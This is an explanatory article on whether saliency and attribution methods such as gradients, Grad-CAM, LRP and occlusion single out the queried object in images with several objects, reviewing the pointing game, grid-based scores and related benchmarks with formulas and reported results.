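# Do saliency explanations pick out the right object in an image with several?

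## What does it mean for a saliency explanation to select an object?

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an image-shaped array of scores for how much each pixel or patch of an image contributed to one output of a trained model. Software usually lays the scores over the image as colour, and the coloured image serves as an explanation of the output. An attribution method computes the map from a model and one input. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods since the early 2010s, mostly for neural networks that classify pictures. People use the maps to debug models, look for biases in training data, and check whether a medical classifier relied on the lesion or on something else in the scan.

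*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests attribution methods on computer-drawn scenes with three to ten objects each. One of its questions is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A model might answer "metal" for a scene with a tiny cyan sphere, a large purple cylinder, a brown sphere and a couple of cubes on a grey floor. Only the cyan sphere determines the answer, so if the model works as intended, a good saliency map highlights that sphere and very little else. If the question changes to the purple cylinder and the picture stays the same, the highlighting should move to the cylinder. A map that behaves this way is selective, whereas one that highlights every object is not, even though it correctly leaves out the floor.

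### The output and the object

The explanation target is the single output that a map explains, here the answer "metal". A network of this kind first computes a raw score, or logit, $S_c$ for every answer $c$ it can give. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The target object is the object the question refers to, here the cyan sphere. A distractor is any other object that the map should not favour. Selectivity is how much the map favours the target over the distractors.

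The explanation target and the target object can differ. They are easy to confuse in image classification because they share a name, so an explanation of the class "dog" is expected to colour the dog. In the sphere example, the explanation target is the word "metal", and only the question identifies the sphere as the target object. If a metal cube stands beside the sphere, a map that colours both might seem a reasonable explanation of "metal", but it would fail to single out the object the question asked about.

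The choice between logit and probability also matters more when several objects are in view. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ran into this when they generated images to maximise a class. They used logits, because a class can gain probability merely by other classes losing score. The same thing happens in a map. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$$

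so a map for the probability of "metal" also contains whatever speaks for or against "rubber", and that evidence may sit on another object. Arras and colleagues explain the logit of the answer the model actually gave. The target need not be a class or an answer, though. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, point out that their method works for any differentiable output, including one word of a caption.

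### How the methods compute a map

Here $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is one input value (one colour channel of one pixel), $f_c(x)$ is the output being explained, and $R_i$ is the score given to $x_i$. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) sorts the methods into those that send a signal backwards through the network, those that weight its internal activations, and those that alter the image and record how the output changes.

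The plain gradient is the oldest and simplest of the backward methods covered here:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues motivate gradient saliency with a linear model, where the size of a weight shows the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. They score each pixel by its largest absolute gradient across the colour channels. This score measures sensitivity, or how much the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly, rather than how much the pixel contributed to the logit's current value.

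Gradient times input tries to get at the contribution:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Under this formula, a pixel whose value is already zero gets no score, however much it affected the output. A black object can therefore be missing from the map when black is coded as zero.

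Both formulas also break down where the network's response has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although without $x$ the output would be 0 instead of 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ (often plain black) and adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

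$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline, and an object with the same colour as the baseline always gets a score of zero.

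Deconvnet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass itself. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed Deconvnet to show what in an image had set off a given unit of the network. They keep that unit's activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and work down to the pixels by repeating three steps: undo the pooling (using a record of where each maximum had been), discard negative values, and apply the layer's filters in transposed form. The methods differ at the ReLU, the element that passes positive values and blocks negative ones. Let $z$ be the value that entered the ReLU on the way up and $R$ the signal that arrives on the way back down. The signal that continues is

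$$\text{gradient: } \mathbb{1}_{z>0}\,R \qquad \text{Deconvnet: } \max(0,R) \qquad \text{guided: } \mathbb{1}_{z>0}\max(0,R)$$

Guided backpropagation comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, who combined the other two rules and got much sharper pictures. They note that neither their rule nor Deconvnet's yields a true gradient. The sharpness can mislead. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", a breed of dog. (Later sections take up why.)

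Grad-CAM, the method Selvaraju and colleagues proposed instead, works at the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of position but its units respond to things like object parts. The layer holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per grid, adds the grids up with those weights, and throws away what is negative:

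$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The final step, which cuts off negative cells, is meant to make the map selective. Selvaraju and colleagues expect those cells to belong to other categories in the image, and without the cut-off their maps sometimes spilled beyond the desired class. The resulting map has only 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, so a tiny sphere may occupy just one or two of them. The map is then stretched to the size of the image.

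Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit at the top and hands it down layer by layer, each unit dividing its share among the units that fed it. Suppose unit $j$ received $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, with activations $z_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and a bias $b_j$. The epsilon rule divides in proportion to what each input contributed, with a small $\epsilon$ to keep the denominator away from zero:

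$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The positive-only rule counts just the contributions that pushed the unit up:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(z_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (z_k w_{kj})^+ + (b_j)^+}\, R_j$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. Say the sphere contributes $+3$ to a unit, a cube contributes $-1$, there is no bias, and the unit has relevance 2 to hand down. The epsilon rule gives the sphere 3 and the cube $-1$. The positive-only rule gives the sphere 2 and the cube nothing. So the two rules can draw quite different pictures of a scene in which one object counts against the answer.

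The epsilon rule is also less of a separate method than it looks. Shrikumar and colleagues chain it across two layers, with $\epsilon$ at zero and the bias included in the denominator:

$$\frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\frac{z_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\cdot z_k = z_i\, w_{ij} w_{jk}$$

In a network made of piecewise-linear parts, the epsilon rule reduces to gradient times input. The intermediate activations cancel, leaving an input times a product of weights, and that product is the gradient along the path. The activations do not cancel under the positive-only rule, because its denominator is not $z_j$.

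Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus slide a grey square across the picture and record the output at every position. The score of a position is the drop in output when the square covers it, $f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\text{covered}})$. One of their pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the network's top label stays "pomeranian", but when the square covers the dog's face and not the ball, the label becomes "tennis ball". The two objects support different outputs, so a map means little unless we know which output it explains. Occlusion can also miss objects in an image with several. If either of two objects would be enough for the answer, covering only one doesn't change the output, and both can score near zero.

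Random masking hides many places at once. In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko draw small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image, shift each by a random amount, and run the model on the image under every mask $M_n$. The score of a pixel is an average of the outputs, weighted by how far each mask left the pixel visible:

$$R_i \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i)$$

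*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's score, ignoring smoothing, as the model's mean output over the masks that keep that pixel. A pixel with no influence therefore gets the overall average, not zero. Only differences between pixels in such a map are informative, and a measure that sums the map's values over the whole image will also include this constant baseline.

Attention maps have a different origin, because the numbers in them are part of the model's own computation. A transformer cuts the image into patches, for example the 14-by-14 grid of the vision transformer in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026). At each layer, a position with query vector $q$ gathers information from patches with key vectors $k_j$ of length $d$, using the weights

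$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Plotting $a_j$ over the patches gives a map. The weights can change with the question, since its words can shape $q$. But the formula has no target $c$, so at a given position the map for "metal" is the same as the map for "rubber". The map shows how much each patch fed into one position in one layer. A model has many layers, each with several sets of weights, so whoever makes the map has to choose among them or average them. The map doesn't show what later layers did with the information.

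With so many definitions, we should expect methods to disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline or how a method removes a pixel, and argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions.

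### Four properties that people confuse

Suppose an image contains six objects of equal size, and the map for "metal" colours them all evenly and leaves the floor blank. The whole of the score then lies on objects, but only one sixth of it lies on the sphere. The map separates the objects from the background without singling out the sphere. Arras and colleagues test for these two results separately, using two ground-truth masks, which are sets of pixels where the explanation ought to lie. One mask contains only the sphere and the other contains every object in the scene. They treat the second as no more than a weak sanity check. Agreement between a map and an annotated region is usually called localisation, and the term covers both results, so a high localisation score is evidence of selectivity only if the image contained distractors.

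Faithfulness is how well the map matches what the model used. Annotators can't mark what the model used, so the common tests alter the image instead. Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels in order of their score and measure how fast the output falls (deletion), or add them to a blurred image and measure how fast it rises (insertion). These tests don't all measure the same quantity. Suppose again that either of two objects would be enough for the model's answer. A map that marks only one of them does well if the test keeps only the marked region, and badly if the test removes it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes published criteria that rank the same two explanations of one output in opposite order.

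A brain-scan study shows that a saliency map can get better at locating an object without becoming more faithful to the model. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a tumour classifier with an extra objective that makes its Grad-CAM maps follow the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the map then fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%, and the share of the score inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. The faithfulness results were mixed. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third test stayed at 0.57. The study used one dataset, one network and one random seed, and the changes in the faithfulness scores are about the size of the spread between test folds, so the evidence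 that faithfulness actually declined is weak.

Plausibility is whether the map looks right to a person. It is the property people notice at a glance, and the least informative about the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training methods that use explanations to steer a classifier away from a known shortcut in a controlled setting. Classifiers with more plausible maps did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and classifiers that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible maps.

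Researchers disagree about where selectivity belongs among these. Selvaraju and colleagues consider it part of a good explanation, so the map for a class should localise that class. Petsiuk and colleagues object that if a classifier relied partly on the road to recognise a car, a map that marks the road is correct but will score poorly when tested against the car's outline. The objection seems right, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) repeats it for current methods, noting that a map can be faithful but poorly localised when the model relies on context. This limits what selectivity can test but doesn't make it useless. A map on a distractor counts against the method, but only when there is independent reason to believe that the model used the target object.

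### Two causes of a map on the wrong object

When the question is about the sphere but the saliency map highlights the purple cylinder, either the model used the cylinder or the method misrepresented what the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues found these two cases very hard to separate. Every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors by the model, errors by the attribution method, and artefacts from altering the image, so they turned to axioms.

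Petsiuk and colleagues describe a likely case of a model using the wrong object. A standard classifier detects a cow in a photograph that contains only sheep, and the saliency map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. They suspect that black sheep were scarce in the training images. The map is computed from the model's outputs on masked images, so the black sheep probably did produce the answer, and a map that highlighted something else would have hidden the mistake. The error can also be much harder to notice than a wrong label. Rao and colleagues show a grid of four photographs with two different breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classifies each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the features of one dog raise the logit for the other's breed, so a map for that breed that highlights both dogs may be accurate.

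To identify the other cause, an error in the explanation method, we need a case where the distractor cannot have affected the output. Rao and colleagues build one by cutting the network's connections so that each photograph in the grid reaches only its own output. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM still highlights a butterfly in a photograph that has no path to the output being explained, so the error comes from Grad-CAM.

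Many misplaced maps probably fall between the sheep and the butterfly. Arras and colleagues suggest that when a model is unsure of its answer, its relevance may really be spread over several objects. In their tests, the maps tended to concentrate more on the target object when they kept only answers to which the model gave a probability above 0.99999. Some of the colour on the purple cylinder could therefore accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, and the rest could come from the method.

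## Why are images with one main object too easy a test?

Researchers have mostly tested attribution methods on classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are each labeled with one object category. Arras and colleagues point out that the labeled object is often in the middle of the photograph and fills much of it. A saliency map can therefore highlight the right object simply because the photograph contains little else.

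Take again the map that colours every object evenly and leaves the background blank. Score it by mass accuracy, the share of the map's total score that lies inside the target's outline. If the target covers an area $A_t$ and all the objects together cover $\sum_j A_j$, then

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{A_t}{\sum_j A_j}$$

With one object, this score is 1, even though the map hasn't selected anything. With $n$ objects of equal size it is $1/n$, so 0.5 for two objects and 0.1 for ten. The score also depends on the objects' sizes. If the target fills 60% of the picture and a single distractor fills 5%, the same map still gets 60/65, or 0.92. A perfectly selective map would get 1, only 0.08 more than this map with no selectivity.

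Tests of this kind still appear for much newer models. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a map that scores a part of the input highly if it consistently gets strong attention across layers. They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and generates text. They used 200 photographs with exactly one annotated object each and always asked "What is in the image?" The maps averaged 0.602 on a measure that reaches 1 when every pixel of the object outranks every pixel of the background. That figure is hard to interpret because they kept the best score among all the words of the answer for each photograph, and they give no score for a random map, which would be roughly the fraction of the picture that the object covers. Even a perfect score would show only that the maps separate the object from the background.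 Lan and colleagues call the study preliminary, and they also show one picture of a child and a dog in which the highlighting follows the words as the model generates them. That picture is some evidence of selectivity, which the 200 scored photographs can't provide because each has only one annotated object.

### The pointing game

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) designed a test for crowded scenes that they call the pointing game. They name a category present in the photograph, compute the map for it, and find the map's highest point. If that point lies on an annotated object of that category, it counts as a hit; otherwise, it counts as a miss. Accuracy is the share of hits within each category, averaged over the categories.

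In the pointing game, a map can score a hit without covering the whole object. The category comes from the annotation, so the classifier need not have predicted it. A hit on any object of the right category counts, so the game can't test whether a map picks out one particular chair in a row of chairs.

Zhang and colleagues ran the pointing game on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC and about 40,000 from COCO, which has 80 categories and many photographs that show several of them. They included a baseline that ignores the photograph and the category and always points at the centre. It scored 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO.

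Because the game is trivial when one large object dominates, they also report scores on a difficult subset. A photograph belongs to the subset for a given category if objects of that category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The centre baseline drops to 42.6% there on VOC and 19.4% on COCO. These are their results for GoogleNet, the classifier on which most of the methods did best:

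| Map | VOC, all (%) | VOC, difficult (%) | COCO, all (%) | COCO, difficult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvnet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

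Grad-CAM developed from the class activation map. Zhang and colleagues propose excitation backprop, which divides a unit's score among its inputs much as LRP's positive-only rule does. Its contrastive version subtracts a second map, computed for "not this category".

Images with one main object make the methods look more alike than they are. On the full VOC set, the gradient beats pointing at the image centre by less than ten points, and all six methods fall within about twelve points of one another. On the difficult subset, the gradient's lead over the centre is nearly nineteen points and the spread between methods is about twenty-three. The contrastive map's lead over the gradient grows too, from 5.8 points to 10.9. Easy images can also give a failing method a respectable score. With an older classifier, CNN-S, LRP scored 68.1% on the full VOC set, slightly less than pointing at the centre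 would have scored.

The difficult subset doesn't isolate the effect of distractors, though. Distractors can't affect the centre baseline, yet its score fell by 27 points on VOC. Much of the added difficulty must therefore come from targets that are smaller or further from the middle. Comparing two methods on the same difficult photographs is safer than comparing one method's scores across the two sets. The most useful comparison is between excitation backprop and its contrastive version, because both are tested on the same small targets and they differ only in the subtraction. The contrastive version scores 11.9 points higher on VOC and 11.2 points higher on COCO.

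A map can also miss the object without being wrong, since the classifier may have relied on something beside the object, like the road in the earlier example of the car. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph in which the map for "sink" peaks on the faucet, and they suspect that the network learned to rely on faucets because sinks usually have them.

Always pointing at the centre is still a strong baseline ten years later. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on a video classifier, using 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes drawn around the hands and objects. Pointing at the centre of every frame was right 70% of the time, which matched integrated gradients and beat Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, at 66%. The paper's own method reached 81%, and MambaLRP, a version of LRP adapted to this kind of network, reached 90%. A random map scored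 44%, since the boxes fill about half of the frame.

Trędowicz and colleagues also compared each method's map for the predicted action with its map for the runner-up. The correlation between the two maps was 0.70 for MambaLRP, the best method at pointing, and 0.32 for integrated gradients, which pointed no better than the centre. The classes in this dataset are defined by what the hands do, so the two likeliest actions may well involve the same hands and the same object. MambaLRP's high correlation therefore doesn't show that it finds the salient object whatever the class. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the runner-up with a random class, MambaLRP's correlation fell to about −0.09, while Layer-CAM's stayed at 0.70. Layer-CAM's maps do seem to depend little on the class. The pointing score can't show whether MambaLRP just finds the salient object, because the test doesn't require a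 map to distinguish between objects.

### Coarse maps and tied maxima

The pointing game reduces a map to its highest point, so the result depends on the map's resolution. Zhang and colleagues' class activation maps were only seven cells across on the shorter side, so they widened every target by a margin of 15 pixels to compare these maps fairly with finer ones. They also blurred the gradient, Deconvnet and LRP maps, whose peaks were sparse and noisy. The margin makes small objects easier to hit. A target of 30 by 30 pixels grows to 60 by 60, four times the area, and some of the extra area may lie on a neighbouring distractor.

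A different problem arises when many pixels share the highest score. LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used methods, divide the image into patches of similar colour called superpixels, hide random sets of them, and fit a simple model that predicts the output from which ones are visible. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, so a whole region shares the highest one. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a median of 1,031 tied pixels for KernelSHAP and 1,104 for LIME, on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Quantus, a common software package for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels falls on the target.

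With a vision transformer and 565 ImageNet photographs, KernelSHAP had the highest pointing game score under this rule, 0.961. When the score was instead the chance that a single pixel drawn from the tied region hits the target, KernelSHAP fell to 0.833 and LIME fell from 0.897 to 0.693. LRP-γ, a variant of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, has a single highest pixel, so it stayed at 0.873, ahead of both. When all maps were averaged over cells of 16 by 16 pixels, LRP-γ rose to 0.968, KernelSHAP came to 0.903, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, rose from 0.706 to 0.835. None of these changes is related to which object the model used.

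The tie rule is especially bad for measuring selectivity. A map that gives six objects the same highest value scores a hit whichever of them is the target. Choosing one of the tied pixels at random would instead give the map an average score of 1/6 if the objects are the same size. If the rule is taken literally, a map with the same value at every pixel of the image also scores a hit.

### Covering an object and telling it apart

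Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and the order of their own two methods reversed. This time they used each map to draw a box around the dominant object. They kept the pixels above some multiple of the map's mean value, drew the tightest box around them, and compared it with the annotated box. They scored the match by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and counted a score below 0.5 as an error.

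With GoogleNet, the contrastive map got the box wrong in 57.0% of the photographs and the non-contrastive map in 38.7%. The non-contrastive map had the lowest error of all the methods compared, slightly below the 38.8% of a competing method that needs 10 to 50 passes through the network for each map. Plain gradients had an error of 41.6%. Someone who had seen only this test would have rejected the contrastive map, even though it was the best method for finding objects in images with many of them.

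Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the contrastive map usually marking just the most distinctive part of an object. Suppose it marks a dog's head, and the box around the head covers a fifth of the box around the dog. The pointing game counts this as a hit, but the box test counts it as an error because the overlap is only 0.2. A map that spreads over the whole dog passes the box test, even if it would also have spread over a cat had one been there. The tuning fits this explanation, because when they chose a threshold for each method on separate photographs, the best one for the contrastive map was zero, which keeps every positive pixel.

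Coverage is a poor measure of an explanation, though it is a reasonable one for a tool that draws boxes around objects. Arras and colleagues observe that a classifier may rely on only part of an object, in which case a map that fills the whole outline would misrepresent what the model used.

The same trade-off appears within a single dataset when Zhang and colleagues match phrases from captions to regions of photographs. They ranked candidate regions by the map's score inside each one, adjusted for area. The non-contrastive map put a correct region first for 28.5% of phrases, and the contrastive map did so for 26.2%. For regions smaller than a quarter of the image, the contrastive map did better, with 21.2% against 15.0%. Gradient maps got 24.3% overall but only 7.6% on the small regions, about the same as the 7.7% from ranking the candidates by their original scores without a map.

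Changing the photographs can still change the ranking of current methods. *Playing the Network Backward* tested the same vision transformer on photographs from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. In the pointing game, LRP-γ beat an attention-based method called GAE on ImageNet, 0.873 to 0.743, but GAE won on VOC, 0.712 to 0.591. The tie rule probably helped GAE, whose maps consist of uniform square patches. By mass accuracy, LRP-γ stayed ahead on VOC, 0.403 to 0.355, though both methods scored far lower than on ImageNet, where LRP-γ had 0.644 and GAE 0.533. Distractors are one likely reason for the drop. Another is that the classifier had learned ImageNet's categories, so the map for a VOC horse had to explain the output "sorrel", a particular kind of horse, even if the model gave a different answer.

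### Should a map from an ImageNet classifier be selective at all?

So far the remedy seems to be to use photographs with more objects in them. Arras and colleagues doubt that this is enough when the model is an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Such a network, they argue, detects every important feature in the image whatever class one asks about. Only the last layer turns the features into class scores. In symbols, if $h_k(x)$ are the features that reach the last layer, the logit of class $c$ is

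$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, h_k(x) + b_c \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = \sum_k w_{ck}\, \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x}$$

An ImageNet classifier computes the same features, with the same derivatives, whether the map is for "elephant" or "zebra". The gradients for the two classes differ only in the last-layer weights $w_{ck}$. Arras and colleagues are therefore not surprised that maps for different classes look alike. They add that the classifier has always had one object to recognise per picture, so it never had to learn to tell two apart. They conclude that selectivity between classes may be "a slightly overstated goal" for these models. A network that answers questions differs because the question changes the features themselves.

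The argument establishes where class information can enter, but not that the maps must be alike. The weights may be enough to tell the classes apart. If stripes count for "zebra" and against "elephant", an accurate map for "elephant" should treat the zebra very differently from the elephant. Zhang and colleagues show maps of a picture with both animals, made using a GoogleNet trained only on ImageNet. Excitation backprop's map for "elephant" fails to suppress the zebra, while the contrastive map picks out the elephant much more clearly. The network contained the class information, and the contrastive method recovered more of it. However, this is a single picture, chosen to illustrate the method.

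Zhang and colleagues' pointing-game results are broader but bear less directly on the doubt. For these tests they retrained the output layer on VOC or COCO with an objective that allows several categories to be correct at once, and Arras and colleagues explicitly exempt classifiers trained that way. But the retraining left the features learned from ImageNet unchanged, and with those features the contrastive map still found the right category in 72.3% of the difficult VOC cases. The shared features alone therefore can't explain why maps are unselective.

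The remaining doubt is whether a poor score is the fault of the explanation or the classifier. Ordinary ImageNet training doesn't stop the logit for "elephant" from rising when the network detects some feature of the zebra, as happened with the two breeds of dog in the grid that Rao and colleagues show. A test that lowers a map's score for colouring both animals would then be measuring the classifier.

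## What do grids of several images reveal?

Researchers can build an image with several objects by pasting together photographs that each show one. If a two-by-two grid has a goldfish in the top-left cell and a bus, a teapot and an owl in the others, the saliency map for "goldfish" should concentrate in the top-left cell. Nobody has to outline the fish, because its photograph already has a class label and the edges of its cell serve as the ground-truth mask. Pointing at the centre no longer helps, because the four photographs meet there.

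### Scoring a grid

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, adapted the pointing game to such grids. Their version, now usually called the grid pointing game, uses the whole map and not just its highest point. Let $A_c^+(p)$ be the score that the map for class $c$ gives to pixel $p$, with negative scores set to zero. The result for class $c$ is the share of positive attribution that falls in its own cell:

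$$L_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } c} A_c^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A_c^+(p)}$$

A perfectly selective map scores 1. A map spread evenly over a grid of $n$ by $n$ photographs scores $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 for a two-by-two grid and 0.11 for the three-by-three grids that Böhle and colleagues used. Each class may appear only once per grid. Böhle and colleagues built their grids from the photographs that the network classified most confidently, since there is little reason to expect a map to pick out a photograph that the network can't recognise on its own.

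*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) uses mosaics, which are grids of two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs. A map that spreads attribution evenly gets 0.5, so Focus scores look higher than grid pointing scores for maps of the same quality. If a map gives each target photograph three times as much attribution as each other photograph, it scores $6/8 = 0.75$ on a mosaic but only $3/6 = 0.5$ on a two-by-two grid with one target.

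These are their mean Focus scores on 10,000 mosaics of ImageNet photographs, for three classifiers:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. The LRP maps use the positive-only rule in most layers. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad score barely higher than an even map. On mosaics of cats and dogs they score at most about 0.01 above it, even though the classifiers there are right at least 96% of the time. LRP's scores vary more than the table shows. On photographs of indoor scenes, it scored 0.92 with ResNet-18 but 0.60 with VGG16, where Grad-CAM scored 0.82.

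Arias-Duart and colleagues also checked that the score depends on what the classifier has learned. Grad-CAM scored 0.94 on cat mosaics with a trained VGG16 and 0.49 with one whose weights were random. Randomising only the top layer lowered the score to about 0.5. Scores were also higher when the two cats were next to each other, especially in the top row, so the researchers placed the photographs at random in the main tests.

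Testing on grids can reverse a ranking of methods based on ordinary photographs. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) scored seven methods on vision transformers, both on grids and by the share of attribution inside the object's box in single ImageNet photographs. On a transformer trained without labels, LeGrad, which adds up gradients with respect to each layer's attention maps, had the second-highest box score (82.3%) and the lowest grid score (29.0%). On another transformer, LeGrad scored higher than a version of LRP made for attention layers on boxes (80.1% to 60.8%) but lower on grids (47.7% to 58.4%). A map that covers any prominent object would produce this pattern. The grid scores may not be comparable with those of other studies, because *DAVE* describes its grid score as a test of where the map's maximum falls, which is not the original definition.

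### When two cells support the same class

The grid score assumes that only the goldfish photograph speaks for "goldfish". This can fail when photographs share features, as with the two breeds of dog described earlier. In the convolutional networks that Rao and colleagues tested, the network computes a class score at each position and averages over the whole grid. The logit for a class is therefore an average over the four cells:

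$$S_c = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(S_c^{(1)} + S_c^{(2)} + S_c^{(3)} + S_c^{(4)}\right)$$

Suppose the cell with breed A contributes 12 to the sum for "breed A", the cell with breed B contributes 4 because the dogs have similar fur, and the other two contribute nothing. An accurate map places $12/16$ of its attribution in the correct cell and scores 0.75, while a map that omitted the other dog's influence would score 1.

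Using only confidently classified photographs doesn't exclude this. Rao and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.99, reasoning that such a photograph should contain little positive evidence for other classes. But confidence depends only on differences between logits. If a network gives "breed B" a probability of 0.99, its logit for B must exceed its logit for A by at least $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. The logit for A can still be well above zero, as it is in the example if B's logit is 12.

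Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, show how much this freedom can affect a map. They keep a trained network fixed and change only its last layer, which turns the features $h$ into logits $w_c \cdot h$. If we add the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class, every logit changes by the same amount:

$$w_c' \cdot h = w_c \cdot h + \Delta w \cdot h$$

Making the same change to every class's logit alters the saliency maps but leaves the probabilities exactly the same for every image, because softmax cancels the change. In one example, LRP's grid score for the class "bighorn" is 65.7% with one last layer and 11.9% with another that gives the same probabilities. A low score can therefore come from a part of the logit that has no effect on the classifier's answer. Explaining the difference between two logits removes that part, which may be one reason why contrastive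 maps do well.

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, can give the same loss to two different last layers. Binary cross-entropy scores each class separately and penalises a network for raising the logits of absent classes. Gairola and colleagues found that training the last layer this way, with the rest of the network unchanged, gave clearly more class-specific maps. A grid score therefore depends on how the classifier was trained as well as on the attribution method.

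Arias-Duart and colleagues used the same ambiguity to find biases in the classifier. They looked for pairs of classes with low Focus scores and examined the maps by eye. In one mosaic, part of the map for "peacock" lay on the head of an iguana, on a round scale that resembles the eyespot of a peacock feather. In others, the map for "classroom" located the classroom poorly when no tables were visible. They treated these low scores as evidence about the model, although they treated low scores as evidence about the explanation methods when comparing those methods. The two readings are compatible only if Grad-CAM, which they used for the search, is reliable in those mosaics, and the grid alone can't establish that.

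### Cutting the cells apart

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed the ambiguity by changing the network. Their test, DiFull (short for "fully disconnected"), works in four steps:

1. The network's convolutional layers process each photograph separately, so no filter ever covers parts of two photographs.
2. Each photograph gets its own copy of the classification head, which pools features from that photograph only.
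3. The attribution method explains a logit from one of these heads, for example the one for the top-left photograph.
4. The grid score is computed as before, over the whole grid.
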